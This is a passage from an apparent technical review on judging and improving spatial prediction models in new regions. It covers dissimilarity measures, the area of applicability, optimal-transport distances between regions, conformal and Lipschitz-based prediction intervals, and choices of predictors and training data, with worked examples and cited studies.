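Ecologists who predict where species can live were checking for unfamiliar conditions before 2020. Their best-known tool is the multivariate environmental similarity surface, or MESS, which Elith, Kearney and Phillips introduced in 2010. It scores a new place on each predictor separately and keeps the worst score. A value at the median of the training data scores 100, one at the edge of their range scores about 0, and one beyond the range gets a negative score that grows with the distance. For a forest at 12 °C on Mount Cameroon, with Ploton's training pixels between 22.1 and 26.5 °C, the temperature score is

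100 × (12 − 22.1) / (26.5 − 22.1) = −230

MESS is easy to interpret because it identifies which predictor makes a site dissimilar to the training data. But it treats predictors one at a time, so it does not flag a hot, wet site if the training data include hot, dry sites and cool, wet ones.

A *convex hull* accounts for combinations of predictor values. With two predictors, it is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the training points on a graph. If the training sites are either hot and dry or cool and wet, a hot, wet site falls outside the hull. A mild, moderately wet site midway between the two groups falls inside, even if no training point is near it.

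| New site | MESS | Convex hull | Dissimilarity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colder than any training site | warns | warns | warns |
| Familiar values in a new combination | no warning | warns | warns |
| Gap between two groups of training sites | no warning | no warning | warns |

The index flags a place only when its value passes a threshold, so it may not flag a place slightly beyond the data. In the earlier example, the place at (1.5, 0) lies outside the convex hull of the three training sites but inside their area of applicability. *Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) extends MESS with a tool that measures both values outside the training range and changes in the correlation between predictors.

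These methods suit tables of climate and soil values. For satellite images, distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity, because two images of the same field in different light can differ more than images of a field and a car park. Detectors for images therefore compare the trained network's internal activations. *Distribution shifts at scale*, by Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2025), pools the activations for known images with those for images from unknown places and sorts them into groups. Groups with few known images count as unfamiliar, and a second classifier learns to recognise such cases.

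Unfamiliar images account for only part of the large errors. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) reports this for a model that predicts the number of fungal species in soil from image embeddings. The tenth of samples with the largest errors contributed 39.7 percent of the total error, while the tenth with the most unusual embeddings contributed about 16.5 percent, or 1.65 times its proportional share. Selecting a tenth by sampling density, a much simpler measure, did about as well, at 1.67 times. A user who discarded the tenth with the most unusual embeddings would still keep most of the worst predictions. The model did poorly in the Siberian Arctic and at isolated sites, where training data were sparse.

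### Choices that move the boundary

The area of applicability depends on the cross-validation folds because they affect its threshold. Suppose the sites at (0, 0) and (1, 0) share a fold and (0, 1) forms another. The nearest site to (1, 0) in a different fold is now (0, 1), at a distance of 1.41, and the threshold rises from 0.88 to 1.24. A new place at (2.2, 0), with an index of 1.05, moves from outside the area to inside it, although neither the data nor the place has changed.

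Meyer and Pebesma show the effect on a map with 500 training points in 50 tight clusters:

| Test | Cross-validation RMSE | Area of applicability | True RMSE inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.019 | small, close to the clusters | 0.022 |
| One cluster held out at a time | 0.036 | much larger | 0.046 |

Both rows are defensible. Testing with random folds gives a small error that applies to a small area, while holding out clusters gives a larger error that applies to a larger area. The true errors were about 16 and 28 percent above the estimates, respectively. The results become misleading when someone combines the error from the first test with the area from the second, or publishes an area without its error.

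In Linnenbrink's Amazon simulation, restriction to the area of applicability also brought the cross-validation estimates for the completely new region closer to the truth.

Meyer and Pebesma also suggest running several cross-validations with folds made from clusters in predictor space. Three large clusters leave big gaps between training and test data, while many small ones leave hardly any. Pooling the results gives a curve of error against the index over a wider range. In the clustered example, this raised the highest index they could assess from 0.50 to 0.79. A user who can tolerate an RMSE of, say, 0.1 can then keep only the pixels whose expected error is lower. Above 0.79, the training data provide no test cases for estimating the error.

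The importance weights matter too. In the example with 50 training points, the correlation between the index and the true absolute error was 0.71 with the weights and 0.62 without them. But importance reflects what varied in the training data, and that can hide a danger. The crop example, with yield = 2 × rain + 3 × soil, makes this visible. Suppose that somebody had mapped soil quality after all, that it hardly varied in region A, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that rain had a standard deviation of 1. For a model that has learned the formula, shuffling a predictor with slope β and standard deviation σ raises the squared error by 2β²σ². So

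weight of rain = 2 × 2² × 1² = 8

weight of soil = 2 × 3² × 0.05² = 0.045

In region B, soil quality is 2 instead of 1, a difference of 20 standard deviations. After weighting, this difference has a length of 20 × 0.045 = 0.9, while one unit of rain has a length of 8. The soil difference therefore counts for about a ninth as much in the index, even though it changes the yield by 3 and the unit of rain changes it by only 2. If rain is normally distributed, the soil difference adds only about 0.1 to the index of a field whose rainfall matches a training site. Noise in real data could also mask the tiny soil effect in region A and push its weight closer to zero.

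One remedy is to weight all predictors equally, or to have a subject expert choose the weights. Meyer and Pebesma mention expert weights for planning fieldwork before any model exists. Equal weights have the opposite fault of excluding places that are unusual only in irrelevant respects. Importance can also be measured in different ways. The old-growth study takes its weights from XGBoost, a boosted-tree program that records how much each predictor improves the fit, so its boundary could differ from one based on shuffling.

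Even a change of units can move the boundary. For example, a model might have one predictor, annual rainfall, with training sites at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 millimetres and a new site at 4,000 millimetres.

| Scale | Index of the new site | Threshold | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetres | 2.0 | 1.0 | no |
| Logarithm of millimetres | 0.75 | 0.75 | just |

A random forest depends only on the order of each predictor's training values, so it gives a new site essentially the same prediction whether a predictor is on its original or a logarithmic scale. Meyer and Pebesma list their method's sensitivity to scale as an open problem. Where a predictor spans several orders of magnitude, it would make sense to calculate the area of applicability on both scales and treat places that fall inside it on only one scale as doubtful.

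### Distances between whole regions

The dissimilarity index describes single places, but someone with surveys from several countries may want to know which of them most resembles a country without surveys. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a distance between whole regions, called GeoSpOT, for this purpose. Unlike the area of applicability, it does not need a trained model.

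The method comes from *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest total cost. Each data point in the source region holds an equal share of the goods, each point in the target region must receive an equal share, and moving a share between two unlike points is expensive. The cost of pairing a source point z with a target point z′ combines two distances:

cost(z, z′) = λ × (distance in features)ᵖ + (1 − λ) × (distance in location)ᵖ

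The feature distance compares embeddings of, for example, two images. The location distance is either the distance over the Earth's surface or the difference between two embeddings from a location encoder. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance, and p is a chosen power. GeoSpOT is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

GeoSpOT = min over all plans π of Σ π(z, z′) × cost(z, z′)

where π(z, z′) is the share that travels from z to z′.

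Suppose that each region has two images and that the costs, with λ = 0.5 and p = 1, are as follows:

| | Target image 1 | Target image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source image 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Source image 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The first entry could come from a feature distance of 0.1 and a location distance of 0.3. Pairing 1 with 1 and 2 with 2 gives an average distance of ½ × (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.35, and the other pairing gives ½ × (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.65. The distance between the regions is the smaller value, 0.35. For thousands of images, Zhang and colleagues use a faster approximation, corrected so that the distance from a region to itself is zero.

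They then checked whether this distance predicts how much accuracy a model loses. For each pair of countries, they trained one classifier on the source country and another on the target country, and tested both in the target country. If the first reaches 40 percent accuracy and the second 50, the transfer loss is 20 percent. They used four collections: photographs from Flickr in 62 countries, the captions of those photographs, satellite images of buildings and land use in 25 countries, and crowd-sourced photographs of everyday objects in 19. The table gives the size of the rank correlation between distance and loss, where 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by distance also ranks them by loss.

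| Distance used | Flickr photographs | Flickr captions | Satellite images | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance over the Earth's surface | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Image or text features | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| GeoCLIP location encoder | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Features and GeoCLIP together | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

GeoCLIP needs only coordinates, so the third row can be computed before anyone has collected images in the target country. It does nearly as well as the image features on photographs and better on captions and satellite images. The Flickr results may overstate its performance, since GeoCLIP was trained on Flickr photographs, but that can't explain its lead on satellite images. It also beat SatCLIP there, the encoder trained on satellite images, which reached 0.49.

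The poor result for plain geographic distance is less conclusive than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues divided all the costs for each pair of countries by the largest cost in that pair before the calculation. Nearly all the distances between two small countries are about equal, so dividing by the largest makes them all close to 1, whether the countries are 500 or 10,000 kilometres apart. Zhang and colleagues do observe that many pairs of countries cluster at high values when they use geographic distance alone.

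Even the best distance measure accounts for only 56 percent of the variation in transfer loss on Flickr photographs and 15 percent on everyday objects. The 3,782 pairs formed from the 62 countries are not independent tests, because a country with unusual photographs affects all 122 pairs it belongs to. All the tasks involve classifying images or text, and nobody has yet shown that the distance works for quantities such as biomass or soil carbon.

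Zhang's group also used it to choose training data. Their procedure picks the source country closest to the target, then repeatedly adds whichever country brings the pooled data closest to the target. For Brazil, it selected Argentina and Colombia but also France and Portugal. With a budget of 2,000 Flickr images, countries chosen this way always gave better models than countries chosen at random. They beat spreading the same budget over all available countries only for some numbers of selected countries. Adding more countries helped for China, hardly mattered for Brazil and made models worse for the United States, where Canada was the closest match by every distance. The researchers describe the experiment as a demonstration of feasibility. A user without test data in the target country would not know how many countries to pick.

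*Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility* found a similar pattern using different methods. Models of commuting and travel flows between places made larger errors where the new area's features differed more from those of the training area, and smaller errors where the new area had stronger spatial autocorrelation. The study estimated these associations after measuring the errors, so they don't show how well one could have predicted errors in another city.

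### Familiar conditions, different response

None of these measures uses the response in the target region, so none can detect a conditional shift. In the original crop example, where nobody has mapped soil quality and rain is the only predictor, every field in region B has a dissimilarity index of 0 and lies inside the area of applicability, the convex hull and the training range. The model's predictions are still 3 too low for every field.

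Adding location helps only indirectly. GeoSpOT with a location encoder would put some distance between regions A and B because they are different places. Distant countries tend to differ in ways that images do not record, which may partly explain why GeoCLIP did better than image features on satellite images. But the distance would be the same even if soil quality were equal in both regions and the model worked perfectly in B.

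The same limit appears in real data from flux towers. At the 40 warmest towers, Fries and colleagues found that the excess error under familiar conditions was much larger for evapotranspiration than for photosynthesis, although the same 13 predictors describe the same hours in both cases. A measure based on predictors could distinguish the two responses only through the importance weights, which come from the training towers.

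Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the area of applicability is a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee, because it doesn't account for drivers missing from the model. Their simulations could not show how much this matters, because they calculated each response from climate variables that the model had. The relation was therefore the same all over Europe, and gaps in coverage caused most of the errors. Schumacher's simulation has the same design. Both teams expect their measures to track the true error less closely where the predictors explain less of the response.

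The measures can also give false alarms, because a high index means that the data cannot confirm a prediction, which may still be right. In the earlier example of eleven points on y = 2x from 0 to 5, the mean distance between points is 2 and neighbours are 0.5 apart, so the threshold with one point held out at a time is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. A place at x = 8 has an index of 3 / 2 = 1.5, far above the threshold. If y = 2x still holds there, a straight line predicts the value exactly, while a random forest is about 6 too low. Both models get the same index because the weight of a single predictor cancels out.

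Independent tests on real measurements are scarce. The most direct one is *Testing spatial out-of-sample area of influence for grain forecasting models* (Davenport, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which predicted maize yields in 158 districts of Burkina Faso, Kenya, Malawi and Somalia from rainfall, evaporative demand, satellite greenness, cropland share and soil data. The researchers trained random forests on one country and tested them on the others, then trained on three and tested on the fourth, and compared the errors with the dissimilarity index.

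Davenport and colleagues report that predictions tended to be more accurate where the index was lower, but the evidence for this is weak. The figure that relates the index to accuracy includes only districts with an average error of 45 percent or less, and only pairs of training and test countries in which error fell as rainfall increased, as the researchers had expected. This selection removes the largest errors, which are needed to test whether the index can identify failures. Over all districts, the relation between error and rainfall was noisy.

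The error is also measured as a percentage of yield, so dry, low-yielding districts would look harder to predict even if the model had the same error in tonnes per hectare everywhere. An error of 0.3 tonnes per hectare is 19 percent of the average yield in Kenya and 59 percent in Somalia.

Maize also has drivers that none of these predictors measure directly, and Davenport's group names irrigation, farm management and the supply and cost of labour. Two districts with the same rain, soil and cropland share get an index close to 0 relative to each other, even if only one has canals. The model's most important predictors were cropland share and the two soil variables, which do not change over time in these data. The group suspects that these stand in for many local effects, as clay content did in the random forest at the coal-ash sites.

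So far, the evidence that the index finds errors comes mainly from simulations that gave the model every driver it needed. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026), a review of models for floods, wildfires and similar hazards, concludes that an analysis of the area of applicability complements an independent test but cannot replace it. The United States appears most often among the 110 studies that the review could map. The review advises researchers to publish where they tested a model and the environmental conditions there, because worldwide data coverage does not show that a model works in every country covered.

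## Can prediction intervals be trusted in a new region?

Some maps give each pixel a range as well as a single value, such as 180 to 420 tonnes of biomass per hectare. If the ranges are 90 percent *prediction intervals*, nine in ten should contain the true value. The share that do is the *coverage*, which Nowosad and colleagues recommend checking against withheld measurements. Width matters too, because an interval from zero to infinity would always contain the true biomass.

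### Intervals from forests and ensembles

A *quantile regression forest* is a random forest that keeps every training response in its leaves instead of only their average. For a new place, it collects the training points that share a leaf with that place and gives more weight to those that do so in many trees. The 90 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th weighted percentile of their responses. This assumes that the response at the new place varies as it does among those training points.

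Outside the training range, the interval fails in the same way as the forest's point prediction. In the example of eleven points on y = 2x, the leaf with the points at x = 4, 4.5 and 5 contains the responses 8, 9 and 10. At x = 8, an interval from that leaf still runs from about 8 to 10, but the true value is 16 if y keeps rising. Nowosad and colleagues warn that these forests do not give trustworthy intervals when they extrapolate. The intervals can also miss their target coverage without any change of region. In *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025), the coverage of 80 percent intervals from default forests averaged 80.3 percent but ranged from 69.8 to 90.4 percent across individual settings.

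Other algorithms can estimate percentiles directly by minimising a different penalty. For the 95th percentile, the *pinball loss* penalises each unit of underestimate 19 times as much as each unit of overestimate. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) obtained well-calibrated percentiles this way, for both low and high predicted trees. The soil fungi model in *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* did slightly worse, with 90 percent intervals that covered 85.4 percent of the held-out samples. These intervals tended to be wider where the model's errors were larger, with a correlation of 0.47. Both results are for data similar to the training data. When the predictors fall outside the training range, the percentiles are extrapolations, like any other prediction.

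An *ensemble* bases its interval on the spread of predictions from several models, fitted from different random starts or to random resamples of the data (the *bootstrap*). This spread shows how much the fitted model depends on chance, but omits the scatter of individual measurements around the average. For the straight line fitted to eleven evenly spaced points, the error in predicting a new observation in the middle of the data has 1.09 times the noise variance, and only 0.09 of that comes from uncertainty about the line. A 90 percent interval based on the 0.09 alone would cover about 36 percent of new measurements.

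One can add the missing scatter, but the bootstrap also assumes independent measurements, and measurements from clustered plots are not independent. Far from the data, disagreement among the models is a warning only if they extrapolate differently, which the deep networks in the air quality experiment did but decision trees do not.

### Conformal prediction with 99 errors

*Conformal prediction* takes the width of the interval from errors the model has already made, and it works with any model. The usual version has four steps:

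1. Set some measurements aside at random and train the model on the rest.
2. Predict the measurements set aside, the *calibration data*, and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign. Suppose there are 99.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest.
4. For any new place, the interval is the prediction plus or minus that error.

The new place's error and the 99 calibration errors make 100. If nothing distinguishes the new place from the calibration points, its error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The interval covers the truth when that rank is 90 or lower, so the probability is exactly 90 percent. Statisticians call this condition *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the 100 errors would not change their joint distribution. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, and a bad model only makes the interval wider. For m calibration errors,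 the rule uses the error with rank 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up. With fewer than nine errors, no such rank exists and the interval is infinitely wide.

The 90 percent coverage is an average over the whole region. If half of the region is lowland and half is mountain, the intervals could cover 99 percent of the true values in the lowland and 81 percent in the mountains. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier proofs that no method can guarantee 90 percent coverage at every place, for every possible distribution, unless its intervals are infinitely wide.

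A new region usually breaks exchangeability. Suppose that errors at home follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With plenty of calibration data, the interval is plus or minus 1.645. The table shows the share of true values this interval covers elsewhere:

| Errors in the new region | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 99.9% |
| Standard deviation 1 | 90% |
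| Standard deviation 1.5 | 73% |
| Standard deviation 2 | 59% |
| Standard deviation 1, predictions 3 too low | 9% |

The last row shows the crop model in region B, with some noise added to the yields. A user in the new region sees the same interval, plus or minus 1.645, in all five cases.

Even within the mapped area, clustered data make prediction intervals too narrow when calibration points are set aside at random. As in random cross-validation, those points lie close to the training data, so their errors are smaller than the errors across the rest of the map. A mapmaker could use the errors from distance-matched folds instead, but the actual coverage of a 90 percent interval would then depend on how well the distances match.

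Errors affect totals and averages most when they share a direction. Suppose a district has 10,000 pixels, each with an error of standard deviation 50. The error of the district's average has a standard deviation of 0.5 if the pixels' errors are independent, and 50 if they are all the same. Nowosad and colleagues note that mapmakers largely ignore such correlations. In a new region with a missing driver, the standard deviation may be closer to 50 than to 0.5.

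### Reweighting the errors

Tibshirani and colleagues repair conformal prediction for covariate shift by giving each calibration error the importance weight of its predictor values. Take the dry and wet land from the earlier example, where dry land had a weight of 0.375 and wet land 3.5. Let 80 of the 99 calibration errors come from dry land and 19 from wet land. A new wet place adds its own weight of 3.5, so the total is

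80 × 0.375 + 19 × 3.5 + 3.5 = 100

Each wet error now counts for 3.5 percent and each dry one for 0.375 percent. The new place's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large. It then adds up the shares, starting from the smallest error, until they reach 90 percent. If the largest errors all come from wet land, the total is 89.5 percent at the third-largest error and 93 percent at the second-largest, so the second-largest error sets the interval. Ordinary conformal prediction would have used the tenth-largest.

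If the new place's own weight exceeds a tenth of the total, the weights of the calibration data add up to less than 90 percent, so the interval is infinite. This is sensible when the calibration data contain almost nothing like the new place.

Tibshirani's group tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test points to favour certain predictor values, and averaged the coverage of 90 percent intervals over 5,000 random splits:

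| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary intervals | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary intervals | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, weights estimated with a classifier | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from split to split with weights than it did without a shift, because the weights reduce the effective sample size. The experiment was also set up so that it met both conditions that *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out for the method: the relation between predictors and outcome is unchanged, and the calibration data cover the target's predictor values.

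Outside such an experiment, mapmakers must estimate the weights from the predictors of the two regions, which can remove the warning that an infinite interval gives. When Tibshirani's group used a random forest as the classifier, it sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a point came from the shifted data, which makes the weight infinite. So they capped the probabilities at 0.99, which limits any weight to 99. With such a cap, a swamp could get a finite interval based on errors from dry and wet land, even though the calibration data include no swamps.

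### Using errors from nearby

Mao, Martin and Reich (2020) prove in *Valid model-free spatial prediction* that spatial data are exchangeable whenever the measured locations and the new one are independent random draws from the same area, however strongly neighbouring values resemble each other. For these cases they combine conformal prediction with kriging. They divide each error by kriging's standard deviation at that location, so isolated places get wider intervals. In a simulation where some kriging settings were up to 50 percent off, plain kriging's 90 percent intervals covered 83 to 95 percent of the true values, while the conformal ones stayed at 89.7 percent.

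For fixed locations, Mao and colleagues use only errors near the new place, because values within a small enough neighbourhood are approximately exchangeable. The smoothed version weights an error at distance d in proportion to exp(−d²/2η²), where η sets the size of the neighbourhood, and gives the new place itself a weight of 1. The guarantee is approximate and improves as measurements become denser around the new place. Their simulations left out one point of a dense grid at a time, so nearly every test location had close neighbours on all sides.

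The interval can quickly become infinite as the calibration points get farther from the new place. Suppose η is 50 kilometres and all 99 calibration points lie 100 kilometres away. Each point has a weight of 0.135, so the new place has 1 / (1 + 99 × 0.135), or 7 percent, of the total weight, and the interval is finite. At 200 kilometres, each point has a weight of only 0.0003, the new place has 97 percent of the total, and the interval is infinite. A larger η would make it finite again by giving more weight to errors from places that may be quite different.

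*GeoConformal Prediction* (Lou, Luo and Meng, 2024) works with any prediction model and uses distance weights in place of importance weights. On house prices, its intervals covered 93.67 percent of the true values, compared with at most 81.00 percent for bootstrapping. It too assumes that the relation between predictors and response is the same everywhere. Its formula gives the new place no weight of its own, so even a remote place gets a finite interval, based mostly on the nearest calibration points, however far away they are. These finite intervals make the map easier to read but remove the only sign that the errors come from elsewhere.

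### Coverage in states held out of the data

Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, tested three spatial methods on regions without any data. They used a random forest to predict the 2022 average concentration of fine particles at 723 monitors in the contiguous United States. One test held out random groups of monitors, and the other held out each of the 48 states and the District of Columbia in turn. They compared the global and local methods with their own, which puts the calibration errors in order and uses kriging to remove from each the part that earlier errors could predict. The remaining errors are nearly independent of each other, and the method can use all the measurements near a new place to improve its prediction.

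| Method | Coverage, random monitors | Width (µg/m³) | Coverage, whole states | Width (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 88.7% | 5.16 | 87.3% | 5.23 |
| Local | 89.2% | 5.07 | 87.3% | 5.10 |
| Sen and Saha's | 89.8% | 4.85 | 87.9% | 5.13 |

An average loss of two or three points from the nominal 90 percent looks harmless. But the average hides a wide spread between states. For the 19 states with at least 16 monitors, Sen and Saha used half of each state's monitors to estimate how large the errors there were relative to the calibration errors. The other half served to measure coverage:

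| States, by relative size of errors | Average relative size | Predicted coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.60 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| Middle third | 0.93 | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Highest third | 1.38 | 76.9% | 74.4% |

The prediction uses the same calculation as the normal-distribution example above, in which a relative size of 2 gave 59 percent. In the worst third of states, the intervals missed about a quarter of the true values, and in the best third they were far wider than necessary. The calibration errors alone are not enough to sort the states into these groups, because calculating the relative size requires measurements from inside each state.

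This is also a fairly easy test. The random forest's errors were correlated over about 460 kilometres, farther than many states are wide, so monitors across the border still helped. Predicting for a country with no monitors in it or its neighbours would be harder. In a simulation where a whole block had no data and the model of spatial correlation had the right form, the 90 percent intervals from all three spatial methods had 87 to 88 percent coverage, compared with 85 percent for ordinary conformal intervals. The calibration points had close neighbours in the training data, unlike the places in the block.

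### Intervals from an assumption about smoothness

*Lipschitz-Driven Inference* (Burt, Berlinghieri and colleagues, 2025) allows the relation between predictors and response to change from place to place, but assumes that the expected response changes by at most L per kilometre. L is the constant K₁ from the earlier error bound, applied to distance on the ground. The paper's intervals are for a regression coefficient, such as the change in birth weight with air pollution in municipalities without birth records, and not for single predictions.

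The method gives each target place the response measured at the nearest data point and fits the regression to these borrowed values. It then calculates the worst bias, B, that the borrowing could cause for any response surface that respects the limit L. The interval is

estimate ± (B + Δ × standard error)

where the standard error comes from measurement noise, and Δ lies between 1.645 and 1.96 for 95 percent confidence.

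The simplest case is a regression with no predictors, where the only coefficient is the average. Suppose rain is the same everywhere, and soil quality rises from 1 to 2 over the 100 kilometres between regions A and B, so yield rises by 3. An L of 0.03 per kilometre allows for this change. For fields 100 kilometres from the nearest measurement, the bias bound B is 0.03 × 100 = 3, and with a standard error of 0.5 the half-width is 3 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 3.8. Even noise-free measurements would reduce the half-width only to 3, because the bias bound depends on the distance to the nearest measurement. The interval covers the true average in region B even without a soil map, because it is wide enough for any change that L permits. But if the soil changed abruptly at a geological boundary, an L of 0.03 would be too small and coverage would no longer be guaranteed. L therefore has to be chosen from knowledge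 of the subject.

Burt and colleagues compared six methods in a simulation with a growing shift between data and target. Only this method and a Gaussian process consistently reached 95 percent coverage, and the Gaussian process had much wider intervals. Burt, Berlinghieri and Broderick (2025), in *Wrong Model, Right Uncertainty*, extend the approach to yes-or-no responses and counts. In some of their simulations, none of the intervals from the usual methods contained the true coefficient, and these methods confidently gave it the wrong sign. The new intervals stayed valid, including in one simulation that required extrapolation, but the theory still requires data to accumulate around the target places. Without such data, the researchers write, their assumptions don't determine the coefficient.

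### When the relation has changed

Two versions of region B could differ only in soil quality, which nobody has mapped and which equals 1 in one version and 2 in the other. The training data from region A and the rainfall map of B would be the same for both. Any method that uses only these data must therefore produce the same interval for both versions, although the true yields differ by 3. To be valid in both, the interval has to include both yields. Since nothing in the data limits soil quality to 1 or 2, an interval that is valid for every possible region B would have to be infinitely wide. Weighting the calibration errors cannot solve this problem, because each weight depends only on rainfall or location.

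Measuring the response in nine randomly chosen fields in B is enough for an ordinary conformal interval, because 0.9 × (9 + 1) = 9, so the largest of the nine errors sets the width. Its coverage is 90 percent on average, however much the relation has changed. But with so few fields, there is a one in twenty chance that the interval covers less than 72 percent of the region. The interval is also wide, because it has to make up for the full amount by which the predictions are too low. If yields scatter around the true relation with a standard deviation of 1 and the predictions are 3 too low, the half-width is typically about 4.4. Measuring another sixteen fields first, and adding their average error to every prediction, would bring the half-width below 2.

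## Which training methods and data improve prediction in new regions?

Sixteen measured fields are enough to correct the crop model for region B if its predictions are off by a constant. Before anyone has taken measurements in the new region, a mapmaker can still change the predictors, the training method and the training data. Most of these changes have improved predictions slightly, and few have helped on every data set.

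### Choosing predictors with a spatial test

Coordinates and other predictors that mainly reveal location improve predictions near the training plots but worsen them elsewhere. *Forward selection* tries to leave them out. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* describes a version that tests every pair of predictors and keeps the pair with the lowest error in spatial cross-validation. It then adds the predictor that lowers this error most, and repeats this step until no remaining predictor lowers it. With 16 predictors and 20 spatial blocks, testing the 120 possible pairs alone takes 2,400 model fits.

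In *Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications*, Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2019) tested spatial variable selection with random forests in a German forest. One model assigned pixels of an aerial photograph to ten land cover classes, and another predicted leaf area index, the number of layers of leaves above the ground. They scored the land cover model with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect map.

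| Predictors | Land cover, random folds | Land cover, spatial blocks | Leaf area RMSE, random folds | Leaf area RMSE, spatial clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | above 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| Selected with random folds | above 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.23 |
| Selected with spatial folds | 0.87 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.20 |

For land cover, predictor selection with random folds kept only latitude, longitude, elevation and aspect, and the resulting model was nearly useless in new blocks. Selection with spatial folds dropped the coordinates and elevation. *Recursive elimination*, which starts with all predictors and removes the least important ones, removed none for land cover because it measures importance on the training data, where the coordinates rank highest.

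Spatial selection barely improved the spatial scores, but it changed the land cover map a great deal. The map from all 16 predictors had a straight border between beech forest and grassland that does not exist in the photograph, a round patch of Douglas fir on the highest ground, and water on low-lying fields. These errors disappeared after spatial selection. The labelled areas covered too little of the map for these errors to affect the scores much.

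Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Improving performance of spatio-temporal machine learning models using forward feature selection*, found larger gains when testing on held-out measurement locations. Selection raised R² from 0.24 to 0.47 for air temperature in Antarctica, and from 0.49 to 0.55 for soil water on an American farm. The gains may be larger than in the German forest because long time series from a few stations give a model more opportunity to memorise places. For plant species richness in South America, the CAST developers reduced the predictors from 11 to 5. The RMSE in distance-matched folds fell from 33.3 to 32.0 species, while the score in random folds hardly changed.

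The German and South American examples used the same folds to choose the predictors and to score the result. The lowest of many noisy error estimates tends to be too low, so a gain of 0.01 in kappa is not evidence of improvement. An unbiased estimate requires testing on a region that was not used to choose the predictors.

Spatial cross-validation can guide the choice of algorithm and its settings. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023), an overview of testing methods, reports that simpler algorithms tend to predict better beyond the observed area and recommends tuning with spatial cross-validation.

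### Keeping relations that hold in every region

A predictor can be informative in every region yet relate to the response differently in each. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and Turner (2015) look for a subset of predictors for which the distribution of the response given those predictors is the same in all training regions. They prove that this subset is the best choice when an adversary may pick the new region.

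Suppose the training data cover region A, where soil quality is 1, and region B, where it is 2, with the same rainfall in each. A model with rain alone learns yield = 2 × rain + 4.5, which is 1.5 too high for every field in A and 1.5 too low for every field in B. The errors differ by region, so rain alone fails the test. Rain and soil together pass it, because yield = 2 × rain + 3 × soil fits both regions. If all the data came from region A, rain alone would pass too, so the method needs training regions that differ from each other in the way the new region might differ from them.

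Causal predictors, which influence the response rather than merely vary with it, are natural candidates for such a subset. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, each with several domains. On every task, models with all available features were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, in the training domains and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between domains. Training methods designed to find causal relations did not beat ordinary training on the causal features.

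*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a reply to this study, points out that the relation between several of the causal features and the response shifted between domains, while some non-causal features had stable relations. On this reading, the assumptions behind causal generalisation did not hold in the experiments, which leaves open whether causal features would generalise better if they did. That is a fair defence of the theory, but mapmakers still can't rely on causal reasoning alone to pick predictors. They also have to measure how stable each predictor's relation to the response is across regions. None of the 16 tasks involved mapping.

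### Weighting the training data

If the target region is wetter than the training region, one can give wet training plots more influence. Ordinary training minimises the plain average of the errors, and weighted training minimises

Σ w(xᵢ) × error at plot i

with the importance weight w from the dry and wet land example, where it was 0.375 for dry land and 3.5 for wet land. This requires an unchanged relation and training plots in all the target's conditions.

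Weighting training plots to match the target region helps only if the model is too simple to fit different kinds of land separately. Suppose dry land has 100 tonnes of biomass per hectare and wet land has 200, and the model can predict only one value for the whole map. If 80 percent of the training plots are dry, the model predicts 120 without weights and 170 with them. In a target region that is 70 percent wet, weighting reduces the mean squared error from 4,600 to 2,100. A model that can treat dry and wet land separately predicts 100 and 200 with or without weights. Weighting only makes its predictions noisier, because 100 plots with these weights carry about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones.

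Measured effects are small. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, trained a network to recognise the type of building or land use in satellite images, then trained it further with more weight on countries close to the target country. In an Asian subset with 18 countries, accuracy in the worst-off group rose from 26.1 to 27.0 percent, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs of ordinary training. On the global data it rose from 34.9 to 36.4 percent. The weights describe whole countries rather than predictor values, so this is a rough version of the method.

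Zhang and colleagues used GeoSpOT to pick training countries by their optimal-transport distance to the target. This is an extreme case of weighting, in which the distant countries get a weight of zero.

### Matching features and guarding the worst region

Other methods change what the network learns. A neural network turns its inputs into internal features, and a final layer turns these into a prediction. CORAL adds a penalty when the features vary together differently in different regions:

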